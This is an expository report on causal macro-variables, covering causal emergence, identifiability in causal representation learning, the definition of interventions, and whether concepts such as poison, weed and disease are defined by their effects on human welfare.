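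Hoel knew that the result depends on the intervention frequencies. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), he compared a causal system to a communication channel, which carries more information if the sender uses a good code. A system's causal capacity is the most information it can carry under any choice of frequencies, and a coarse description is like a code that comes closer to this limit. In the eight-state system the capacity is 1 bit, which the two coarse states reach without any adjustment of the frequencies. On this reading, coarse variables help people identify which interventions are worth performing, but this doesn't mean that the coarse level contains causal relations that the detailed level lacks.

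In *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt, one of the developers of CFL, and Lin Lin Lee object, among other things, that the theory's uniform frequencies come from the analyst, not from the system. Neutrality, of the kind a randomised trial has when it assigns patients to treatments without favour, does not single out one set of frequencies. If eight states are each set equally often, a group of seven of them is set seven times as often as a group containing only the eighth.

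They also object that maximising effective information produces ambiguous manipulations. A small change to the eight-state system shows the problem. Suppose that the seventh state now jumps to the eighth with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves among the first seven as before. If we group by the chance of reaching the eighth state next, as CFL would, there are three cells, because this chance is 0 for the first six states, 0.3 for the seventh and 1 for the eighth. Giving each coarse state equal frequency, and each microstate within it equal weight, we get:

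| Groups | Effective information |
|---|---|
| First six; seventh; eighth | 0.69 bits |
| First seven; eighth | 0.87 bits |

Effective information is higher for the two groups. But putting the system in one of the first seven states now leads to the eighth with probability 0 or 0.3, depending on which state the experimenter picks. The score averages over this difference, as the trial of total cholesterol did. Eberhardt and Lee's third complaint is that leaving a variable out of a model and then coarsening the rest can give a different result from coarsening first and then leaving the variable out.

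Hoel responded to some of this in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), where he and Renzo Comolatti examined more than a dozen other measures of causal strength from fields including philosophy, psychology and genetics. All of them gave higher values at a coarse level in some systems, so the result isn't specific to effective information. It doesn't follow that the coarse causes are stronger in any deeper sense, because the effect often changes along with the cause. In the original eight-state system, setting the first state leads to the second with a probability of only 1/7, whereas setting the group of seven leads back to that group with certainty. The coarse prediction is more certain because its effect is less specific. Setting the first state also guarantees that the system will stay within the group.

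In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel calculates how much each level adds to a system's causal workings and no longer looks for a single best level. This fits better with the way scientists use several levels at once. But any score for a whole level has to combine many separate causal relations, which means weighting them. Sensible weights would reflect which interventions an agent can perform and how often it expects to use them, and these differ between a household, a doctor and a health department.

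## Can interventional data single out one set of hidden variables?

A doctor who knows about LDL and HDL can measure each of them. In many other cases, nobody can measure the causes directly. A camera records pixels, not the brightness of a lamp or the angle of a filter in front of it. Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover such hidden causes. It assumes that a few latent variables z₁, …, zₙ, some of which may influence others, produce the measurements x through an unknown mixing function g:

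x = g(z₁, …, zₙ).

The learner sees only x and has to work out both g and the latent variables. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that the learner has to find out which latent variables the measurements distinguish before asking the usual question of which of them causes another.

CFL builds variables relative to a chosen effect, whereas causal representation learning usually works without one and relies on how the measurements change under interventions. If such data could determine the latent variables, we would have a reason to call one set of variables correct regardless of which outcome people care about.

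### Rotating two Gaussians

Suppose a sealed machine contains two quantities, X and Y, which vary independently. Each follows the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Sensors on the outside record mixtures of the two, such as 3X + Y. Now define

U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2.

The joint density of X and Y is (1/2π) · e^(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on x² + y². Multiplying out the squares gives u² + v² = x² + y². Changing from (x, y) to (u, v) rotates the axes and flips one of them, which preserves area, so U and V have the same joint distribution as X and Y.

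Every mixture of X and Y is also a mixture of U and V. For example, 3X + Y is about 2.83U + 1.41V. The sensor readings will therefore fit both descriptions equally well, however long the sensors run, and 45 degrees is only one of infinitely many possible angles. Preferring the simpler model doesn't help choose between the descriptions, because neither needs any causal link. In terms of partitions, X and Y together separate the same microstates as U and V together, so the two pairs have the same product but split it differently.

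Suppose the machine also has a knob that raises X by 2 and leaves Y alone. Turning it raises both U and V by about 1.41. If the learner assumes that the knob acts on a single variable, the readings must have moved along that variable's axis. The variable must then be X (or −X), and the other must be Y, because no other mixture is independent of X. Without this assumption, the learner can equally well describe the knob as acting on both U and V. Likewise, a knob that raised U by 2 and left V alone would raise both X and Y by about 1.41.

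Gaussians are a special case. If X and Y were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, U would reach its maximum, √2, only when X and Y were both 1, which would make V 0. U and V would therefore be dependent, and a method that searches for independent variables could rule them out without any intervention. Casini and colleagues (2021) use independent components to detect badly defined variables such as total cholesterol.

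This works only if the sensors add up the hidden quantities without distorting them. Otherwise, one can stretch X and Y separately until each is Gaussian, rotate them, and reverse the stretching. This gives two new independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1 like the originals. Because the mixing function is unknown, the sensor readings could have come from either pair. According to *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025), nobody can separate hidden factors without extra assumptions about both the model and the data.

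### Spirtes's two particles

Spirtes described the underlying problem before causal representation learning existed. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, imagines two particles with positions P₁ and P₂ on a line. Each stays where it is until something moves it. He then redescribes the pair as

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

Nothing is lost, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. The table shows what happens when someone changes one variable and leaves its partner alone:

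| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0, leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each action changes one variable in one description and two in the other. Spirtes concludes that whether an action manipulates only one variable depends on which other variables the description includes.

This is clearest with binary variables. In the water example, let M record whether germs and lead match, meaning that both are present or both are absent. Leaving cloudiness aside, M and germs together describe the water completely, and so do M and lead. Changing M while leaving germs alone means adding or removing lead, and changing M while leaving lead alone means adding or removing germs. So "change M and nothing else" has no definite meaning until we choose which variable to pair with M.

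Redescription can also make a simple system look complicated. If P₁ and P₂ are independent and each have a variance of 1, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither influences the other. They have no hidden common cause either, because the positions constitute C and D instead of causing them. Methods for inferring causes normally treat a correlation like this as evidence of a causal connection.

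In another of Spirtes's examples, A influences B through the rule B = 3A + noise. The same kind of translation, with C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, turns this single link into a feedback loop between C and D with correlated noise. When Spirtes wrote, no known algorithm could reliably recover systems with both loops and correlated noise.

Spirtes accepts that the positions are the real variables in the particle case, since each particle has its own place and changing C alone would require moving both particles in a coordinated way. He doubts that this reasoning helps in the sciences that most need causal inference, because variables such as IQ and personality, or GDP and inflation, do not occupy separate regions of space. Laws, drugs and therapies may also act on mixtures of variables. He suggests that a drug might change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between the two kinds the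 same.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. Such a model has the form x = Bx + e, where B holds the strengths of the causal links and e is noise. For any invertible matrix R, the variables y = Rx satisfy

y = (RBR⁻¹)y + Re,

which is again a linear model. There are as many translations as there are invertible matrices.

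The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Although "grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

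Eberhardt asks how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between such sets of variables. In the examples here, simplicity favours A and B over their translation, but it favours neither X and Y nor their rotation. Interventions can single out one of those last two sets, once someone has settled which interventions act on a single variable.

### What "identifiable" means

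*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) calls a causal representation identifiable if the distribution of the data determines the latent variables and the causal relations among them, up to a stated kind of harmless change. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard. If Z* are the true latent variables and Z the learned ones, there must be a reordering π and invertible functions ψ such that

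Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)) for every j.

Each learned variable is then one of the true variables with a new label and perhaps a new scale, such as Fahrenheit instead of Celsius for temperature. Relabelling and rescaling do not change the partition, because two microstates have the same value on one scale exactly when they have the same value on the other.

Under a weaker standard, the learner recovers variables only in blocks, so it knows the product of the partitions within a block but not how to split that product. A learner who could identify X and Y only as a block could not choose between the pair (X, Y) and the pair (U, V).

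How much the data can determine also depends on the kind of intervention. A hard (or perfect) intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, whereas a soft intervention only changes how the variable responds to them. Suppose rain R washes germs into a reservoir, so the germ load is G = R + N, where N stands for all other influences. An alternative to G is the variable G′ = G + R.

- A sewage leak adds 3 to the germ load whatever the rainfall. This is a soft intervention, and it adds 3 to G′ as well, so the data fit both variables equally well.
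- A chlorination plant holds the germ load at 1 whatever the weather. This is a hard intervention on G, but G′ is now 1 + R and still varies with the rain.

A learner who knows that the plant's intervention was hard can discard G′, but one who has seen only the leak cannot always do so. If germs influence a variable that rain does not influence directly, replacing G with G′ would add a causal link from rain to that variable, which counts against G′. Otherwise the descriptions using G and G′ have the same links.

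### The main theorems

Five papers from 2023 prove results of this kind under different combinations of assumptions: Squires et al., Ahuja et al., Buchholz et al., von Kügelgen et al., and Jin and Syrgkanis. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews the first four, and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) compares its own result with Jin and Syrgkanis's.

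| Paper | Assumptions about causes and mixing | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal relations, linear mixing | One hard intervention on each latent variable | Variables up to order and scale; causal graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial mixing | Hard, or soft with conditions on the variables' ranges | Variables up to order, shift and scale if hard; some mixing remains if soft |
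| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear causal relations with Gaussian noise, nonlinear mixing | One on each latent variable, with unknown targets | Variables up to order and scale; causal graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | No set formula for either; smooth, invertible mixing | Two different hard interventions on each latent variable, with unknown targets | Variables up to order and rescaling; causal graph |
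| Jin and Syrgkanis | No set formula for the mixing | Soft and coupled, each on one latent variable | Causal graph; variables up to order and mixing with certain direct causes, as with G and G′ |

"Coupled" means that the learner knows which datasets come from interventions on the same variable. "Unknown targets" means that the learner knows each dataset involves an intervention on some variable, but not which one.

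In these results, weaker assumptions require more interventions or recover less. Squires and colleagues need only one intervention per variable because they assume linearity, and they show that fewer would not suffice in the worst case. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that assumption but need two interventions per variable. Jin and Syrgkanis allow soft interventions and recover less. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), such results typically identify the hidden variables only up to a class of alternatives that the available interventions determine.

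All five results in the table rely on interventions that each act on one latent variable, but newer results relax this requirement. For linear mixing, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that hard interventions on several unknown variables at a time can be enough, whereas soft ones leave each variable mixed with its direct and indirect causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments* recovers as much as Jin and Syrgkanis do without requiring single-variable or coupled interventions, but it assumes that the causal mechanisms change enough between environments while the mixing stays the same.

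Such changes can help with the sealed machine. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of X rises to 4 and that of Y falls to 0.25. X and Y are independent in both environments. The covariance of U and V is half the difference between the variances of X and Y, so it is 0 in the first environment and 1.875 in the second, where U and V would need a causal link or a common cause. A learner who prefers the description with fewer links will therefore choose X and Y. But if the variances of U and V had changed instead, the same learner would have chosen U and V.

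*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* needs no interventions. It assumes that the latent variables take discrete values and that each connects to only some of the measurements. This condition, like the anchors that Saulus and colleagues use, defines in advance what a single latent variable looks like.

### The part of a variable that interventions reach

CITRIS, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences such as video. At each step, it receives a list of the variables that were intervened on, but not their values. It assumes that variables influence each other only from one step to the next, and it allows a causal variable to have several components.

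Take a lamp that has a brightness and a colour. A person can intervene on the lamp only with a dimmer, which changes its brightness, while its colour drifts by itself from frame to frame. The lamp's state then splits into two parts:

p(lamp | past, I) = p(brightness | past, I) · p(colour | past),

where I records whether someone intervened on the lamp. The colour follows the same rule with or without an intervention. Nothing in the data therefore ties the colour to the lamp instead of, say, the wall behind it. CITRIS can guarantee only the minimal causal variable, which is the smallest part of the lamp's state that carries the whole influence of the intervention. Here that is the brightness.

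The minimal causal variable includes more when people can intervene in more ways, just as the water partition becomes finer when chlorine is available. If the lamp also had a colour control, and the records listed both controls as "lamp", brightness and colour would together form one minimal causal variable. If the records listed the two controls separately and people sometimes used one without the other, the method would look for two variables. How people record interventions therefore affects how many variables the learner finds.

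In 2023, Lippe and colleagues published a version that does not need the list of targets. It uses binary interaction variables, which indicate only whether, for instance, a robot arm is touching a given object. The method still cannot separate a variable from its neighbours if the arm's interactions with them never differ.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, a physical device of the kind introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light sits at one end and a camera at the other, with two rotatable polarising filters between them. The three colour settings and two filter angles are the hidden causes,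 and the images and sensor readings are the measurements.

The relationship between the settings and the images is simple by the standards of the field. The light reaching the camera depends mainly on the colour settings and the angle between the filters. A model trained on images labelled with the true settings could recover all five settings from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

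Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families. The first was the method of Buchholz and colleagues. It received 10,000 images from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five settings. The second was CITRIS. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues ran both methods again on images and readings from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel:

| Measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulation |
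|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: correlation between learned and true causes | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: how well each learned variable predicts its own cause | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: how well learned variables predict a wrong cause, at most | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

On the real images, Buchholz and colleagues' method also returned very different graphs each time it started from new random values. It assumes a mixing function without noise, but the tunnel's lamp flickers and its camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to this mismatch, and the method's much better result on the simulation is consistent with their explanation.

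CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise alone cannot explain its results. The original developers selected among trained models using a step that requires knowing the true causes, so Gamella and colleagues left it out. They cannot rule out that the network design or the amount of data caused the failure.

The third method, by Yao and colleagues, looks for the causes that different sets of measurements share. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though each sensor reading followed its angle almost perfectly. The method's image-processing part never learned to extract the angles.

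These failures show that a learner can satisfy most of a theorem's conditions in a very simple system and still not find the causes. They do not refute the theorems, which assume unlimited data and a perfect search for the best-fitting model. Gamella and colleagues chose the causal relations among the five settings, so they could test only the assumptions about mixing, not those about the causes. They also tested only one method per family, partly because many others had no usable public code.

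In the tunnel, red, green and blue count as the "true" variables because the experimenters can set each of them separately. A lamp with controls for hue, saturation and brightness could produce the same images, but for that lamp, a perfect method that learned from changes to one control at a time would have to return those three variables.

### Which actions count as interventions?

The tunnel's designers know what each control does, but in general someone has to decide which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) that this decision can make a causal model impossible to test.

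They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and his data fit both "A causes B" and "B causes A". Sofia is certain that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and tells him to be more careful. When he finds an action that leaves A's distribution unchanged, she says that she was right, although she would have rejected any action with a different result as the wrong intervention.

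Sofia's rule is circular, because an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the result that the model predicts for that intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the passive observations passes every experimental test. They also show that four requirements, each of which sounds reasonable, together lead to the circular rule for any action that changes the distribution of the variables:

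1. An action with the same result as one of the model's interventions counts as that intervention.
2. One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the model's list.
4. An action that creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

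A testable model requires giving up at least one of these requirements. One option is to treat every action as an intervention on a single variable, which can violate the second requirement. In the sealed machine, turning the knob for X raises both U and V by 1.41. Under this rule, turning the knob counts as an intervention on U, which should leave V unchanged according to the model with U and V, so the experiment refutes that model. The model with X and Y passes the same test, but a second knob that raised X and Y together would refute it too. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may exclude sensible models if people can perform many different actions.

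A second option is to count only perfect interventions, which they illustrate with total cholesterol. In their stylised example, LDL and HDL vary independently, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. In the observational data, one extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra 0.5 on the heart disease score. A treatment that raises LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and the score by 2. Researchers who count the treatment as an intervention on total cholesterol can reject the model without knowing about LDL. Under the circular rule, a defender of the model could say that the treatment also acted on the heart directly.

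Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest way to carry out an intervention. If people who take up smoking also start exercising to compensate, their health doesn't show what smoking alone would do. But the answer then depends on how we measure simplicity. In their example, a person chooses among six positions. Two of the three on the left give a reward and one gives a loss, which suggests that going left gives a reward two thirds of the time. This is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three at random. But if it is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the nearest position on the left, which gives a loss.

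Scientists in established fields usually settle such questions through shared habits. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that these habits are enough when a language model proposes the experiments and a human scientist carries them out, because the two may use "intervene on B only" differently.

### Two laboratories with different knobs

Suppose a second laboratory has the same kind of sealed machine, but its two knobs move U and V one at a time. Each laboratory assumes that each of its knobs acts on one variable. The first finds X and Y, and the second finds U and V. Both have applied the theorems correctly and made no measurement errors.

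If they build a machine with all four knobs and pool their data, they will find that the knobs move the readings in four different directions. Two axes can lie along only two of those directions, so no pair of variables fits the assumption that every knob acts on only one variable. Further data from the same knobs would not help them choose between X and Y and U and V, because under either description two knobs each act on one variable and the other two act on both.

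The pooled data show that the assumption can be wrong, so identifiability is more than a matter of definition. A learner who assumes that each of many knobs acts on one of a few variables makes a claim that the data could contradict, so if a set of variables passes the test, that is evidence for the claim. The evidence is weaker when there are only as many knobs as variables. In either case, the test works only if the learner decides in advance which actions count as acting on one variable, and does not reclassify a knob because its results don't fit.

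An identifiability theorem therefore shows only that, if the system belongs to the assumed class and the interventions are of the assumed kind, no other set of latent variables in that class fits the data, apart from relabelled or rescaled versions. X and Y are the better variables for someone who has only the first laboratory's knobs, because each knob changes only one of them. But the theorem gives the second laboratory no reason to switch to X and Y.

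The recovered variables also don't have to be the ones that matter for a particular outcome. If the machine overheats whenever X + Y exceeds 3, an operator needs to know only whether U is above 3/√2, or about 2.12. An operator with the first laboratory's knobs would then control the machine through X and Y but monitor U to see whether it was overheating.

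## Are concepts such as poison and health defined by effects on human interests?

An operator who wants to keep the sealed machine from overheating sorts its states by how they affect its temperature. People seem to sort many things in the same way, by their effects on human welfare. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are chemically different. Hemlock paralyses the muscles people breathe with, cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and viper venom can stop blood from clotting. We call all three poisons because they harm people who take them in.

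On this view, which we can call the effect account, a value concept is a macro-variable whose effect variable is some part of human welfare. Several everyday words seem to fit:

| Concept | What people sort | Effect they sort it by |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Doses of substances | Injury or death through the body's chemistry |
| Weed | Plants | Damage to the crop or garden they wanted |
| Food | Things a person could swallow | Nourishment without harm |
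| Safe to drink | Water samples | Illness and learning difficulties |

### What the effect settles

The effect account must specify an intervention as well as an effect. People use "poison" for something that kills by changing the body's chemistry when someone swallows, inhales or injects a modest dose. Enough water will kill someone who drinks it, and a ton of carrots will kill someone it falls on, but people don't call either a poison for that reason.

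Once speakers have settled this, whether a mushroom is poisonous is a matter of fact. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, an essay on how to draw category boundaries, distinguishes two ways values might affect a concept. People may care which data their model of the world predicts well, or they may care about features of the model itself. A forager has good reason to learn which mushrooms kill and to ignore which ones are pretty. But if she classifies a deadly mushroom as edible because she is hungry, eating it will still kill her.

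Values also decide where to cut the outcomes. If stomach illness and learning difficulty occur independently in the water example, the chance that a drinker suffers at least one of them is:

| Water | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| No germs or lead | 0.069 |
| Lead only | 0.216 |
| Germs only | 0.43 |
| Germs and lead | 0.52 |

CFL would keep four cells here, but only the first row counts as "safe to drink" for someone who accepts a risk of 0.069 and rejects one of 0.216. Staff on a ward for newborn babies might set the limit at 0.05 and call none of this water safe.

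Sometimes the outcome itself has no clear boundary. One poison might destroy a kidney, while another might destroy most of the brain but leave the body breathing. A toxicologist could predict both outcomes in detail without using the word "fatal". People call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous because they think that someone who loses their brain is gone. If the brain damage is severe but incomplete, doctors may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the patient has died, and further experiments with the poison would not settle the disagreement. Some writers on AI safety call a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends this closely on the values of whoever draws it.

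### Are poisons and weeds real kinds?

Philosophers disagree about whether a grouping like "poison" is a real kind, and Thorell (2023) sets out the main positions in *Health and Disease*. Essentialists usually require the members of a natural kind to share microphysical properties that don't depend on their relations to anything else. "Poison" fails this test because hemlock would be harmless to people if human nerves worked differently, even if the plant stayed the same. Cluster theories define a kind by properties that tend to occur together, in one version because a common mechanism produces them. "Poison" fails here too, because poisons injure people by different mechanisms.

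John Dupré's promiscuous realism is more permissive, holding that there are countless real ways to classify the world and that each may suit some human purposes better than others. On this view "poison" is a real category, but so is "poisons and things heavier than a piano". The effect account explains why we have a word for only the first. Giving someone a fatal poison has a fairly definite effect, whereas giving them something from the second category could have almost any effect.

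The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes weeds and vermin as classes that depend on human interests, although their members are natural kinds that scientists can investigate. A botanist can study dandelions without knowing what any gardener wants. Whether a dandelion is a weed depends on where it grows, because it is a nuisance in a lawn but a crop in a salad grower's field. The microstate must therefore include the plant's surroundings as well as the plant.

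### Things to save from a fire

Psychologists have tested whether people form such groups. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that ordinary categories follow features that occur together in nature. Birds have wings, feathers and beaks, so they stand out as a group even to someone with no particular purpose. Lawrence Barsalou studied groups that cut across these clusters. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people don't normally see children, pets and family heirlooms as a category, but during a house fire they are all things to save.

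Barsalou called such groups ad hoc categories, and used the broader term "goal-derived" to include those that people use regularly. Some become so useful that they get their own word, such as "food", which covers things that are edible, nutritious and tasty. It includes apples, salmon and bread but excludes most plants, animals and manufactured things.

Barsalou's experiments compared what makes something a good example of its category. Good examples of birds or mammals resemble the other members, as a dog resembles other mammals more than a dolphin does. Goal-derived categories showed equally strong differences between good and bad examples, but these were predicted by closeness to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the goal, rather than by resemblance to other members. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, even though few foods come near it.

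Ideals also affected ordinary categories. People judged a vegetable more typical the more nutritious it was and the more it resembled other vegetables. In a 2000 study of trees, Elizabeth Lynch and colleagues found that ideals differed between groups of people.

These results are good evidence that human goals shape how people organise concepts, including some that look purely botanical. They are weaker evidence that goals set the boundaries of those concepts. Participants who agree that spinach is a better vegetable than iceberg lettuce may still agree that both are vegetables, and an egg is not a vegetable however nutritious it is. Botany and cooking play a large part in determining what counts as a vegetable, and nutrition helps to rank the things that do.

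### Is disease a fact about bodies or a harm to people?

The most developed dispute about whether human interests belong in a definition is about health. Christopher Boorse argued in the 1970s that they don't. On his biostatistical theory, an organ is healthy if it performs its functions at least as efficiently as is statistically normal for people of the same age and sex, and diseased otherwise. Boorse measures efficiency by how much the organ contributes to survival or reproduction. Thorell illustrates this with Anna, a forty-year-old woman with a leaking heart valve. Her heart contributes less to her survival than the hearts of most women her age do, so on this theory it is diseased, whatever she or anyone else thinks about it.

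Boorse's theory also groups states of an organ by their effects on survival and reproduction, and then draws the line for health at the statistical norm. Unlike the effect account of poison, it uses an effect that biologists can study without asking what is good for anyone. But because the line is statistical, if most women of forty came to have leaking valves, Anna's heart would oddly count as healthy even though it pumped no better.

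Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis, from 1992, adds a second condition. A disorder requires that some internal mechanism fails to perform its natural function, and also that this failure harms the person, as the person's culture judges harm. Boorse and Wakefield agree that dysfunction is necessary and that it is a factual matter, so they agree about most cases:

| | Harmful to the person | Harmless to the person |
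|---|---|---|
| Dysfunction | Severe emphysema: a disorder for both | A small healed scar in the lung: a disorder for Boorse only |
| No dysfunction | A dangerous but normal childbirth: a disorder for neither | Brown eyes: a disorder for neither |

Childbirth is a counterexample to the simplest version of the effect account, on which effects on welfare are enough to make something a disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that childbirth has historically killed many women, yet it is not a disease. Whether effects on welfare are necessary for something to be a disease is still an open question.

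Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, gives cases of dysfunction that he says doctors don't regard as disorders, including healthy carriers of an infection, people who are HIV-positive but not ill, harmless mutations, and situs inversus totalis, in which the internal organs mirror their usual arrangement. He argues that Boorse confuses a diseased part with a diseased person, since a pathologist may find something wrong with a few cells in someone who is completely healthy.

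Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replies that doctors draw no such distinction. Someone with a diseased lung has a lung disease, and so is not in perfect health. He argues that Wakefield's examples either involve no dysfunction, as with mirrored organs, or are considered disorders in medicine, as with latent HIV infection and the typhoid carrier state.

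Boorse's best evidence concerns emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the lung's air spaces. Pathology textbooks define it by this damage, and by that definition as much as half the population may have it, mostly without symptoms. A medical overview puts its prevalence at 18 people in 1,000. Boorse takes the gap as a sign that pathologists and clinicians use the same word for different things. Part of the gap arises because the survey behind the lower figure counted only people whose doctor had told them they had the disease. But the overview still called that figure the prevalence, which suggests that it used "emphysema" for the illness seen in patients rather than for the lung damage itself.

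*A clarification on the Boorse–Wakefield debate about health* (2022) points out that the two philosophers' accounts compete only if they aim at the same concept. Boorse may be analysing a theoretical idea of abnormality and Wakefield the one that doctors use to decide whom to help, in which case they could both be right. Boorse accepts that anyone can build value-laden concepts on top of his, such as "disease that insurance should cover". Wakefield sees no good evidence that pathologists have a separate concept and thinks that laypeople share the ordinary one.

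Wakefield's single concept of disorder is hard to apply to plants. Dussault (2021), in *Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis of disorder and the problem of defining harm*, objects that an account tied to well-being cannot apply to plants and fungi, which have no experiences. Yet plants get diseases. Defining plant disease by human interests doesn't solve the problem, because a fungus that kills bindweed gives it a disease even when the gardener wants the bindweed dead.

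Letting a culture's values decide what counts as harm causes a different problem. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Wakefield's analysis can explain this without deciding whether homosexuality involves a dysfunction, since changing social values led people to see it as harmless. By the same reasoning, homosexuality would meet the harm condition in a culture that judged it harmful. Boorse's *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024) argues that Wakefield should delete his remarks on social values altogether. Defining disorder by actual harm instead of the culture's opinion would avoid the worst of this problem, but it would require an account of harm that doesn't depend on who is judging. People also dispute whose interests should count.

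Some harms are also present only some of the time. Someone with a certain enzyme deficiency, for example, suffers pain only after eating particular foods. *The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense* therefore treats the harm of a disorder as a kind of damage. In this report's terms, one can compare bodies by their effects across a range of possible meals, just as chlorine changed the grouping of water samples. The deficiency then matters even for a person who never eats the food.

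Boorse's version still depends partly on human choices. Thorell accepts a similar naturalism but holds that the reasons for choosing one measure of health over another involve values. Someone has to choose survival and reproduction as the effects to track, and decide to compare people with others of their own age and sex. Once those choices are made, a cardiologist can judge whether Anna's valve is healthy.

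Health therefore supports the idea that such concepts group states by their effects, but only some uses of the concept support the idea that those effects are always on human welfare. Physiology can define health by effects on survival and reproduction, but a health service deciding whom to treat cannot, because it would then have to treat harmless lung scars.

### The perfect forgery and the broken promise

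Suppose a forger copies a painting so well that no viewer, dealer or laboratory will ever tell the copy from the original. If someone swaps them overnight, every visitor has the same experiences as before. Or suppose a woman promises her dying brother that she will scatter his ashes at sea, then throws them in a bin and tells nobody. If the effect variable is what people experience, the two paintings belong to the same cell, and so do keeping and breaking the promise. Many people still think there is something wrong with the forgery, and most think the sister acted wrongly.

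One reply is that real forgeries and broken promises usually have consequences, because buyers find out and friends stop trusting each other. This may explain why people came to care about authenticity and promises, but not why they still care in these two cases, which have no such consequences.

A better reply is to drop the restriction to experience. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a paper on teaching human values to AI systems, defines an outcome as a set of possible worlds and a person's values as a function that assigns a value to each outcome. One outcome is the set of worlds in which the ashes reach the sea. Whether they reach it depends on what the sister does, so the result is an effect of her action even if nobody ever learns of it. She frustrated her brother's interest in the ashes reaching the sea.

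This covers the result she promised, but it doesn't fully capture whether she kept her promise. If a stranger finds the ashes in the bin and, moved by the name on the urn, takes them out to sea, the brother gets what he wanted, but his sister has still broken her word. To separate this case from a kept promise, the outcome has to include who did what and why.

The forgery is an even harder case. The two canvases might be alike in every present detail and lead to all the same later events, differing only in their histories. We could add the painter's identity to the microstate and name "the museum has the original" as the outcome. But that outcome would then be a function of the microstate, like the number of contaminants in a water sample, rather than something the painting causes. Calling it an effect would only restate that people value originals. The objection therefore succeeds for authenticity,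 and for the part of promising that concerns the promiser's own conduct.

### Is the definition circular?

If poison is whatever harms people's interests, we need to know what an interest is. "Interest" looks like another value concept, and defining interests by their effects on human interests would be circular.

We can define many of these concepts without circularity by using outcomes that are easier to check. We can define a fatal poison by death, and we can usually tell whether someone is dead without a theory of interests. Similarly, we can define "weed" by effects on crops and "safe to drink" by whether drinking something causes illness.

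A chain of definitions by effects has to end somewhere, usually in words such as "harm", "well-being" and "happiness". The effect account has nothing more basic with which to define these words. Suppose a surgeon could implant an electrode that kept someone in constant pleasure. Measuring the pleasure wouldn't settle whether this is happiness in the sense that people want for their children, because much of the question is whether such a life is good.

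Boorse avoids the circularity by defining health in terms of survival and reproduction, but these outcomes can differ from what is good for a person. For example, a vasectomy reduces a man's capacity to reproduce, but it can be good for him if he wants no more children.

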